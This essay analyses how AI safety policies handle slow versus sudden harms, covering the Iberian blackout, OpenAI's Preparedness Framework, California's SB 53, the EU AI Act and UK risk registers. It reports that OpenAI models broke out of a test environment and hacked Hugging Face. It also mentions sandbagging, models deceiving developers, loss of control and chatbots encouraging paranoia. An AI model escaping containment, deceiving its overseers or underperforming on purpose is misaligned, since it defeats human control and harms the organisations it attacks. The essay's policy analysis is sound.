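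Trains stopped, card payments failed, and many people lost their phone signal as the batteries at mobile masts ran down. Several people died, including some who inhaled fumes from a generator. The blackout was a harder test than the CrowdStrike failure because electricity and much of the communications network failed at the same time.

Even so, Portugal's transmission grid was running again soon after midnight and Spain's by about four in the morning. Engineers restarted hydroelectric stations that can start without outside electricity, and used them to restore other parts of the grid. They also drew power from France and Morocco. The grid had not suffered widespread physical damage, partly because the automatic disconnections that spread the blackout had also protected the equipment, so engineers did not have to rebuild it.

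In the terms of Danziger and Barabási's model, α was below 1, meaning that the restart did not depend completely on public communications or on electricity from the same grid. Hydroelectric stations, batteries and lines to other countries can seem redundant for years, and a government might be tempted to neglect them to save money.

### Attacks on several continents at once

A record of successful recoveries is weaker evidence of future recovery than it might seem, even for similar events. Suppose 30 regional blackouts had all ended in recovery. If each had a 10% chance of lasting indefinitely, there would still be about a 4% chance of all 30 ending in recovery. Engineers' knowledge of how to restart a grid is better evidence than the count, and it suggests that the chance of an ordinary blackout lasting indefinitely is far below 10%.

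But applying that knowledge depends partly on help being available. France could send electricity to Spain because France still had some. If several continents lost power together, they would compete for the same specialists, fuel and spare parts. Large transformers are usually built to order, in factories that also need electricity, and can take more than a year to replace. An attack that destroyed many of them would therefore be much harder to recover from than one that only switched them off.

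The length of an outage also matters. Hospitals, water companies and phone networks can get through many outages on batteries and diesel, but they need deliveries if the power stays off for weeks. Fuel stations need electricity for their pumps, and drivers need some way to be paid. Most of these systems still have reserves after sixteen hours, so the Iberian recovery is weak evidence of what would happen once those reserves ran out.

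A failure of this kind could kill a great many people, but permanent collapse would require more than that. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a civilisation can recover without reproducing its present institutions or technologies, as long as enough capacity for a viable human future survives. Hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity, so their survival does not depend on restarting a grid, though many would still be in danger because they rely on imported food, fuel or medicine.

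Engineers could also restore infrastructure gradually. A single hydroelectric station with a working town around it could supply a workshop, which could repair parts for the next station. The collapse would be permanent only if something defeated such efforts nearly everywhere for generations. Repeated attacks might do this for a time, but the attackers would themselves need working computers, electricity and food.

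A cyberattack could more plausibly lead to an existential catastrophe by starting a war. A government that lost its power grid might blame a nuclear-armed rival and retaliate before its experts had established who was responsible. Poor digital security would then be a risk factor, and the war would do most of the lasting damage.

### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in its 2026 evaluations that the newest models could carry out longer and more complex attacks on simulated computer networks with little human help. The institute cautions that these simulations are easier targets than many real networks because they have no defenders watching for intruders and responding. Success in them shows that a model has some of the skills an attacker needs, but not that it could get into a well-defended power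 company, let alone keep a country's electricity off.

Better AI could matter most for attacks on many targets at once. Grids use different equipment and software, so attacking several has required a lot of specialist work, and AI could do some of it. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of disabling each of three grids, the chance of disabling all three is one in a thousand. If AI raises each chance to 50%, the chance of disabling all three rises to one in eight, which is 125 times higher.

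The same arithmetic works for defenders. If AI helps each grid operator reduce an attacker's chance from 50% to 10%, the combined attack becomes 125 times less likely to succeed. Operators can use AI to find weaknesses in their own software, and unlike most outsiders, they have permission to inspect every system and don't need to hide while they do it. A software company can protect thousands of organisations by fixing a flaw in a widely used program, whereas an attacker still has to get into each one.

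However, a fix protects only those who install it. Industrial equipment can stay in use for decades, and a power station can't always stop for an update. Small water companies and hospitals may have no one to install it. AI may therefore widen the gap between well-protected organisations and poorly protected ones, even if it helps defenders on the whole.

Updating millions of machines quickly can protect them before attackers exploit a weakness, but a faulty update can disable them all. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of those machines and waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed. But waiting leaves the other 99% exposed, which becomes more dangerous as AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw.

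## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the harms it leaves out

OpenAI has undertaken to test for three dangerous capabilities before it releases a frontier model: help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each capability has its own tests, and the results can delay a release. Until April 2025 the list also included persuasion, the entry most closely connected with slow damage to trust and elections.

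OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the capabilities the company tracks and the rules for adding new ones. It sets two thresholds for each capability. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by enabling someone with basic technical training to create a known biological threat. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and even while it is developing a Critical one. A committee of senior staff reviews the test results, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

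### The five criteria

A capability joins the list only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars |
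| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in those hands |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or no feasible remedy can prevent them |

The last criterion excludes fewer slow harms than it seems to, because the word "or" means a harm has to meet only one half of it. A harm that nobody could remedy would meet the criterion however long it took. Even the first half allows a slow build-up, because it concerns what happens once the outcome has occurred. If small disruptions weakened a country for thirty years and its banks and power stations then failed in a week, people would feel the collapse immediately. The end of Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario could therefore meet the criterion. OpenAI has itself relied on the second half, since one of its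 reasons for tracking AI self-improvement is that a rapid acceleration in AI could be irremediable.

The fifth criterion excludes harms that are both slow and repairable, which is reasonable in a policy about extreme dangers. But people can repair most political damage in its early years and may be unable to later. OpenAI doesn't say whether a harm counts as repairable if people could stop it now, or only if they could recover once it was complete. The wording fits the second reading better, and a slow harm is more likely to meet the criterion under that reading.

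The severity criterion probably excludes more harms. It counts deaths, injuries and money, but not rights. If a government used AI to end free elections without much bloodshed or economic damage, the harm might not qualify even if the regime lasted forever. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would qualify, even if the damage were repaired in five years. Australia's Robodebt scheme falls far below the economic threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Its total redress of about A$2.4 billion is less than 2% of $200 billion, the lowest amount that phrase could mean.

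OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst dangers get attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with many lesser harms in other ways. Bostrom gives a similar reason for keeping the concept of existential risk narrow. The definition of severe harm sets no limit on how long the damage can take to occur. If AI-assisted fraud cost 300 million people $100 a year each, the losses would reach $300 billion in ten years, enough to count as severe.

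### Would a loss of trust in evidence qualify?

Suppose OpenAI had to decide whether to track how much its models contribute to a loss of trust in evidence. This loss would occur if people could no longer tell genuine recordings and documents from forged ones and stopped relying on either.

The risk is plausible in OpenAI's sense. Because of the liar's dividend, a minister filmed taking a bribe could stay in office. Further steps would be needed to cause thousands of deaths. For example, people might dismiss genuine footage of full hospitals early in a pandemic and take no precautions. Each extra step makes the path less likely, but the criterion requires only that the path be identifiable.

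Measurement is the biggest obstacle. OpenAI could test how realistic a model's forgeries are, just as researchers have measured how persuasive chatbots are, but the results would have to closely predict the harm. That is plausible for biological weapons, where a lack of expertise is one of the main things holding attackers back. The harm from forgeries depends much more on how many circulate and on whether courts and newspapers have other ways to check what happened, so the same video generator could do much more damage in one country than in another. Robodebt is an extreme example of the mismatch between capability and harm, because its central calculation was division and it would have received the lowest possible score on any test of dangerous capabilities.

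The loss of trust kills nobody directly, so whether the harm is severe depends on how much of the later damage one attributes to it. If 50,000 people died in a badly handled pandemic, somebody would have to estimate how many would have lived if the public had believed the evidence, and then how much of the disbelief was due to AI. People could dispute both estimates.

Novelty is hard to judge because the criterion also covers scale, cost and who is responsible, so forgery with AI can count as new even though forgery is ancient. Suppose that in 2021 a specialist needed a week to make a convincing fake video. A campaign using 100,000 of them would have needed about 2,000 people for a year, which at $100,000 per person comes to $200 million. A rich government could have paid for that, so the campaign would be new if a small extremist group could now run it with AI, but not if a rich government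 did.

Loss of trust in evidence would be gradual and probably repairable, so it would meet the fifth criterion only if people had also lost confidence in every institution that could vouch for anything. It would therefore probably fail the test, but it would fail on measurement before anyone had to consider its speed.

OpenAI has been more flexible about AI self-improvement, even though faster research doesn't kill anyone directly either. The company tracks it because research could outrun human oversight and let other dangers grow, which makes it a risk factor in Ord's sense. A loss of trust could do harm in the same indirect way. The main difference is that OpenAI can measure the speed of its own research, but there is no comparable measure of public trust. One sign of the Critical level, for example, is that a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in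 2024, for several months in a row.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), to deal with catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. Persuasion was one of the categories it tracked. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

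OpenAI dropped persuasion from version 2, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It was also helping to develop a technical standard for recording where images and videos come from, and supporting bills on the subject in Florida and California.

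There is a good case for this division of labour. Researchers have made a small open model about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models of the time, so people whose campaign OpenAI refused to help could use another model. A record of where a video came from is also of little use unless camera makers, social media platforms and newspapers adopt the same standard, which no AI company can arrange alone.

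OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue more broadly for what they call AI resilience, in remarks quoted in the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They want society to build up the organisations and systems it would need to withstand disruptions from AI and recover quickly. They compare this to making driving safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping people from driving. But carmakers install the seat belts and crash-test their cars, and governments count the road deaths, so the comparison supports sharing the work, with testing as part of the manufacturer's share.

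Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He argues that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical level even if it had tried to prepare, and that a preparedness policy is supposed to track risks long before they become problems.

Current models seem to be far below that level. Even when AI out-persuaded champion debaters, most of its effect on people's opinions faded within ten months. This supports OpenAI's view that persuasion is not yet a severe danger, but it is a weak reason to stop tracking the risk. When OpenAI published version 2, it said that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but it kept tracking both.

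OpenAI could also have moved persuasion to Research Categories, a second list that Version 2 introduced for capabilities that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The list includes nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on safety tests. For everything on the list, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop better ways to measure it and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. If persuasion was too hard to measure, it belonged on this list, and leaving it off is harder to defend than removing it from the main one.

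The division of labour also needs someone to do society's part. A named committee at OpenAI reviews each tracked danger against a written threshold, but no outside body has a similar duty for persuasion. Outsiders would struggle to take on that duty because they can't see how people use OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's Model Spec covers some of what the Preparedness Framework leaves out. OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, which means that models should help people make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. This comes close to what Kulveit and colleagues want to protect. However, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company says current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. Even a model that followed it perfectly in every conversation could still replace the people whose work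 gives them political influence.

### Which version is in force

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. A few weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun.

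OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and still linked to the announcement of version 2. At the end of September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for the safety documents it wants to require before frontier training runs. It seems not to have replaced version 2 by mid-November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, so version 2 is probably still in force. If so, OpenAI did not meet the expectation it stated in version 2, that it would update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level.

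The changes OpenAI has made since July mostly address sudden dangers. It has isolated its test environments more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. Such an alarm is useful when a model is breaking into a network, but it could not detect a change in society over five years. Four outside organisations will also examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes work on whether models secretly act against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice, but no work on how the models affect the public. These priorities are understandable after a summer of break-ins, and the next version of the framework may well share them.

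### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the new policy exists alongside it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic risk" as a single term for the risks that both sets of laws cover. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from OpenAI's most advanced models, including the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These figures are far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but the "single incident" criterion fits sudden harms better than gradual ones. The $300 billion fraud in the earlier example might never include an incident that cost even $1 million. The definition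 does not strictly exclude such a fraud, because it gives the single-incident case as only one example of a systemic risk.

OpenAI brings persuasion back here as "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and coordinated campaigns to undermine democratic processes. It defines three levels of danger for each of the other categories but none for manipulation. It says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Thirteen months earlier, OpenAI had decided not to make persuasion a Research Category, a designation that would have committed it to work on this problem.

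Google DeepMind went further in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Developers can therefore write such a threshold, but testing whether a model has crossed it is harder. Anthropic left persuasion out of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024 because it considered the capability not yet well enough understood. Version 3 of that policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies on regular risk reports. These could reveal harm that builds up between releases, provided that they cover it.

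### What tests before release can't measure

Some slow harms are hard to find in tests only because they occur in few conversations. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations with Claude. A test of 1,000 similar conversations would have a 47% chance of containing no such case, although a service with 100 million conversations a week would produce about 76,000. A developer can solve this with a bigger test, since 100,000 conversations would contain about 76 cases on average.

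A larger test of a model does not reveal harm that depends on how many organisations use it. Suppose ten employers each use AI to screen job applications, and each system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use one model that always makes the same mistakes, the chance is one in ten, so all ten would reject 100,000 of every million qualified applicants. A test of any one system would show the same 10% error rate in both cases.

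The way people use a model can also change after its release. Suppose a medical model is wrong in 1 case in 100 and doctors catch 95% of its mistakes, so 5 mistakes in every 10,000 cases reach patients. Ten years later, a better model is wrong half as often, but doctors have lost the habit of checking and catch only half of its mistakes. Now 25 mistakes in every 10,000 cases reach patients, five times as many as before, even though each new model did better on its tests than the last.

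Many small increases in risk can also pass one at a time. If ten successive models each increase a danger by 7%, it almost doubles, though no single release looks alarming beside the one before. OpenAI has partly guarded against this by using fixed baselines. It compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to what people could do with the tools of 2021, so gradual progress adds up. A similar baseline would work for persuasion, but less well for a danger that grows because more people use AI, since a model's score doesn't depend on how many users it has.

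Tests before release are still useful because they can reveal traits that contribute to slow harms, such as a tendency to agree with users' delusions. To learn what those traits do over several years, researchers need to follow people after release. A developer could introduce a new feature in some randomly chosen towns a year before others, then compare how well people in both groups recognised false reports or did their jobs without AI. Choosing whole towns would capture some of the effects people have on one another, which a trial that assigned the feature to individual users would mostly miss. It would still miss effects on a whole country, such as changes in tax revenue or laws.

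OpenAI plans some reviews after release. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it will update its risk report if changes in how people use a model materially increase the risk, and it will consider every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need an update. It won't consider an update necessary at that review if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. If a hospital kept the same model for years while its doctors gradually stopped checking the answers, the harm could keep growing without any six-month review requiring an update.

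## California's and the EU's legal definitions of AI risk

OpenAI can rewrite its own safety policies, but laws in California and the European Union require it and its largest rivals to assess certain dangers from their most advanced models. California's law covers disasters that happen in a single incident. The EU's definition is much wider and includes harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole", so its wording could cover a slow erosion of rights.

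### California's single-incident rule

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident.

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

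Suppose AI agents commit a thousand separate thefts over five years, each costing the victims $10 million. The total is $10 billion, ten times SB 53's threshold, but the risk of such thefts is not catastrophic under the law because each theft is only 1% of the threshold. A model with a 1% chance of causing one $2 billion theft could pose a catastrophic risk, although its expected cost is only $20 million, a five-hundredth of what the small thefts cost. Twenty accidents that each killed 50 people and injured nobody else would fall below the threshold for deaths and serious injuries, which is more than 50 people in a single incident.

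SB 53 does not define "incident". A court might well treat a thousand thefts as a single incident if one flaw in one model led to them all in a weekend, but would be much less likely to if unconnected agents committed them over five years.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lost rights unless the loss comes with deaths, injuries or property damage. It also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. If Congress allowed an agency to search everyone's messages with a frontier model, the danger would not count as catastrophic, however long the programme lasted. This is a large gap for anyone worried about permanent dictatorship, since a national government is one of the few organisations that could establish one.

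### Why legislators choose thresholds like these

It is much easier to show what caused harm from a single event than harm that builds up gradually. After a cyberattack, investigators can examine computer logs, identify the model and add up the repair bills. If trust in the courts declined, they would have to work out how much of the decline AI caused, and then how much of that to attribute to each of several developers.

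A threshold also determines when a company's duty begins. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must include the incident's date, which a gradual loss of trust doesn't have, and a company could argue for years about when it should have noticed the loss.

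California's SB 53 mostly regulates what companies disclose. The largest developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and avoid materially false statements about the risk. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. In most such cases, the state would not have to prove that a model had harmed anybody, so the legislature could have required companies to assess slow harms too. But without an agreed way to measure those harms, a company might comply with a few vague pages.

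Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes California as using transparency to build the evidence that later regulation will need, which is another reason to start narrowly. This is sensible, but the evidence will have the same gap as the definition. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. These incidents are catastrophic harms, deaths or injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The summary would not have to include any of the thousand thefts, so legislators could read it every year without learning that the losses had reached $10 billion.

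The California Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has no similar duty for the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York has adopted nearly the same test. The final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, again in a single incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules. The law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts the RAISE Act with most other state AI laws, which deal with issues such as bias and discrimination. American states therefore regulate some harms that fall outside this narrow definition of catastrophe, but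 they do so in separate laws.

### The EU's broader definition

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law, while supporting innovation. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because general-purpose AI models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models. The definition doesn't mention incidents, deaths or money.

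The definition also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This makes the definition much narrower, because a harm that far weaker software could cause just as easily is not a systemic risk, even if it lasts for generations. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a "frontier" model.

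The following invented cases show how differently the two definitions work. The EU answers are less certain because they depend on how regulators and courts interpret the conditions.

| Danger | Catastrophic risk in California? | Systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised AI agent destroys $2 billion of property in one cyberattack | Yes | Very probably |
| AI agents commit a thousand separate thefts of $10 million each | No, unless they count as one incident | Possibly, if only the most advanced models can do it |
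| The most advanced chatbots slowly turn millions of voters towards one party by deceiving them | No | Probably |
| A simple program wrongly rejects a minority's job applications for twenty years | No | Probably not, since it needs no advanced model |

### What developers must assess under the Code of Practice

In 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to meet those duties in some other way. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code's chapter on systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full.

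Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. This definition doesn't cover the main scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where most people lose influence even though AI systems obey their operators.

Harmful manipulation comes closest to slow erosion. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. It mentions possible damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, and doesn't require that damage to be quick. But the emphasis on strategy and targeting seems to exclude a chatbot that gradually weakened people's judgement without anyone intending it.

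For other dangers, signatories have more discretion. They must list possible systemic risks, taking into account examples such as threats to privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and democratic processes, and the concentration of power. They then decide which are systemic risks for their own model, and two companies with similar models could reach opposite conclusions in good faith. A company that identifies concentration of power as a systemic risk must analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, but otherwise the company need not assess it further.

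An appendix lists characteristics that should inform the decision. Three are essential and repeat the legal definition: the risk must be specific to advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Six others contribute to the case for calling a risk systemic:

| Contributing characteristic | Would a slow loss of trust in evidence have it? |
|---|---|
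| It grows with a model's capabilities | Probably, as forgeries improve |
| It grows with a model's reach | Yes |
| It can materialise faster than people can respond | No |
| It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Yes, for example in a pandemic or a disputed election |
| It is difficult or impossible to reverse | Possibly |
| A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | Not usually |

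Speed counts in favour of treating a risk as systemic, but a slow risk can still qualify. The reversibility test includes changes that people could undo only with extraordinary effort, resources or time, so a decline that took a country forty years to repair might meet it, even though it would be nowhere near an existential catastrophe. But the Code uses "compounding" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean that one harm triggers others. A thousand unconnected thefts do not compound just because the losses add up.

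Once a company has identified a risk, some of the Code's methods suit slow harms better than others. Companies must keep monitoring a model after its release, and the suggested methods include talking to the people it affects and supporting outside research on its effects. Tests of the model are less useful for slow harms, since the Code treats 20 working days of testing as appropriate for most risks.

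The Code also requires measurable levels of danger for each of the four compulsory risks, defined by what a model can do. For the remaining risks, companies may use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This flexibility makes sense for the concentration of power, which depends on who owns and uses the models, but it also makes it easier for a company to choose a standard it knows it will meet. The stricter rule has not obviously worked for manipulation. OpenAI's published framework sets no levels for it, so it appears to fall short of the Code, although the unredacted version sent to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, may contain more.

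In practice, companies must assess manipulation but can largely decide for themselves whether to assess any other erosion of rights. Outsiders would struggle to check these decisions because the detailed reports go to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, similarly argues that the Act as a whole leaves critical tasks largely to AI providers, without adequate oversight or effective ways for people to seek redress, and so may protect rights and democracy far less than it promises.

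### Where EU law protects rights more directly

The AI Act deals with most threats to rights by regulating particular uses of AI, however simple the model. An employer who uses a crude program to reject job applicants may therefore have legal duties even if the program poses no systemic risk.

The EU changed several AI Act deadlines in 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

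| Rules | In force from |
|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring, manipulative techniques, untargeted collection of facial images, and emotion recognition at work or school, with some exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
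| Duties for high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit, education, policing, migration and justice | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The bans carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), a victim of the newly banned image generators can complain to the authorities or go straight to court. The law can thus stop small harms one at a time, without anyone having to prove that together they have weakened society.

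The sixteen-month delay to the high-risk rules can exempt some systems for much longer, because a system already on the market when the rules begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change. But a company could install a hiring program in November 2027 and keep it unchanged for many years without meeting the new duties.

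From December 2027, certain organisations will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using high-risk systems, and update the assessment if relevant circumstances change. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a standard form for these assessments, which organisations will have to send to national authorities. The assessments are the nearest thing in the Act to a regular check on lost rights, but each covers one organisation's use of one system, and the developer's separate assessment covers one model. A national authority would have to compare the forms to find mistakes that many organisations shared.

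*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, warns that the AI Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. According to MLex's *Broad definition of AI systems is needed to protect rights* (2025), the agency still wants a broad definition of "AI system" that includes less complex models, along with clearer rules on which uses count as high-risk and more independent oversight. These positions are compatible because a broad definition protects people only if companies can't argue that borderline cases fall outside it.

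The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion resembles California's exception for the federal government, and leaves national constitutions and courts to deal with some of the gravest threats to rights, including some of the most dangerous forms of surveillance.

### Enforcement in late 2026

California and the EU define AI risk differently, but regulators in both places have concentrated on sudden incidents. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and what he calls inadequate safeguards. His office alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, the L.A. Times reports. Neither allegation depends on 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Johnson (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI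 over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

He wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

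At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of paranoia. The alleged harm is spread over many separate conversations, and SB 53's definition of catastrophe excludes harm of that kind. The lawsuits may help particular victims and change how OpenAI designs its products. But courts usually hear such cases after people have been harmed, whereas a risk assessment is meant to find the danger beforehand.

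The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Fines of this size give the Commission far more leverage than California has under SB 53, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit.

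Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the Commission had asked the largest companies about outside testing and how they monitor models after release. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some of the incidents from the press and could still open investigations.

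Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it applies only to models already on the market and the models involved were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If regulators have to argue over whether the law covers a documented break-in, they would probably find it much harder to act on a gradual concentration of power.

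The questions about monitoring could eventually reveal slow harms, but none of the reported questions is about privacy, discrimination or elections. Enforcement began just after the Hugging Face attack, and its first four months are not a fair basis for firm conclusions. So far, though, the EU's broader definition has not led regulators to look publicly for slower dangers.

### Could a law count small harms together?

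The case for an event-based definition is strongest where a regulator has few staff and companies have good lawyers. A rule about a single incident causing a billion dollars in damage is easy to understand, and a company can't escape it by disputing what "society as a whole" means. It also prevents companies from filling their reports with lesser problems while neglecting the risk of a pandemic.

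A broad definition is useful because legislators can't foresee every way AI might cause serious harm. With one, the EU could respond to a new kind of erosion without first passing a new law. But the definition achieves little unless someone decides which slow harms developers must assess and then checks the assessments, and the Code leaves most of that work to the developers.

California could combine the two approaches, at least for losses that can be counted, by keeping its single-incident threshold and adding one for the total cost of similar incidents over twelve months. The thousand thefts, at 200 a year, would then pass $1 billion after six months. The state would need reports of incidents far below the current threshold and would have to decide which were similar enough to add together.

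Regulators can also count some losses of rights. A law could require a new assessment if AI systems wrongly denied jobs or benefits to more than, say, 10,000 people in a year. Regulators would need audits to find the wrongful denials, because people who never learn why they were turned down rarely complain.

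## How official risk assessments separate acute from chronic risks

National governments have to compare dangers as different as floods, terrorism and disinformation before they decide how to prepare. The United Kingdom does this in two documents. The National Risk Register covers emergencies, which officials score for likelihood and impact, while the Chronic Risks Analysis covers slower problems, which they don't score.

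### How officials score an emergency

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers acute risks, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life over many years.

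For each acute risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate the chance that it will happen within five years. For malicious acts such as cyberattacks, they use two years because those threats change faster.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
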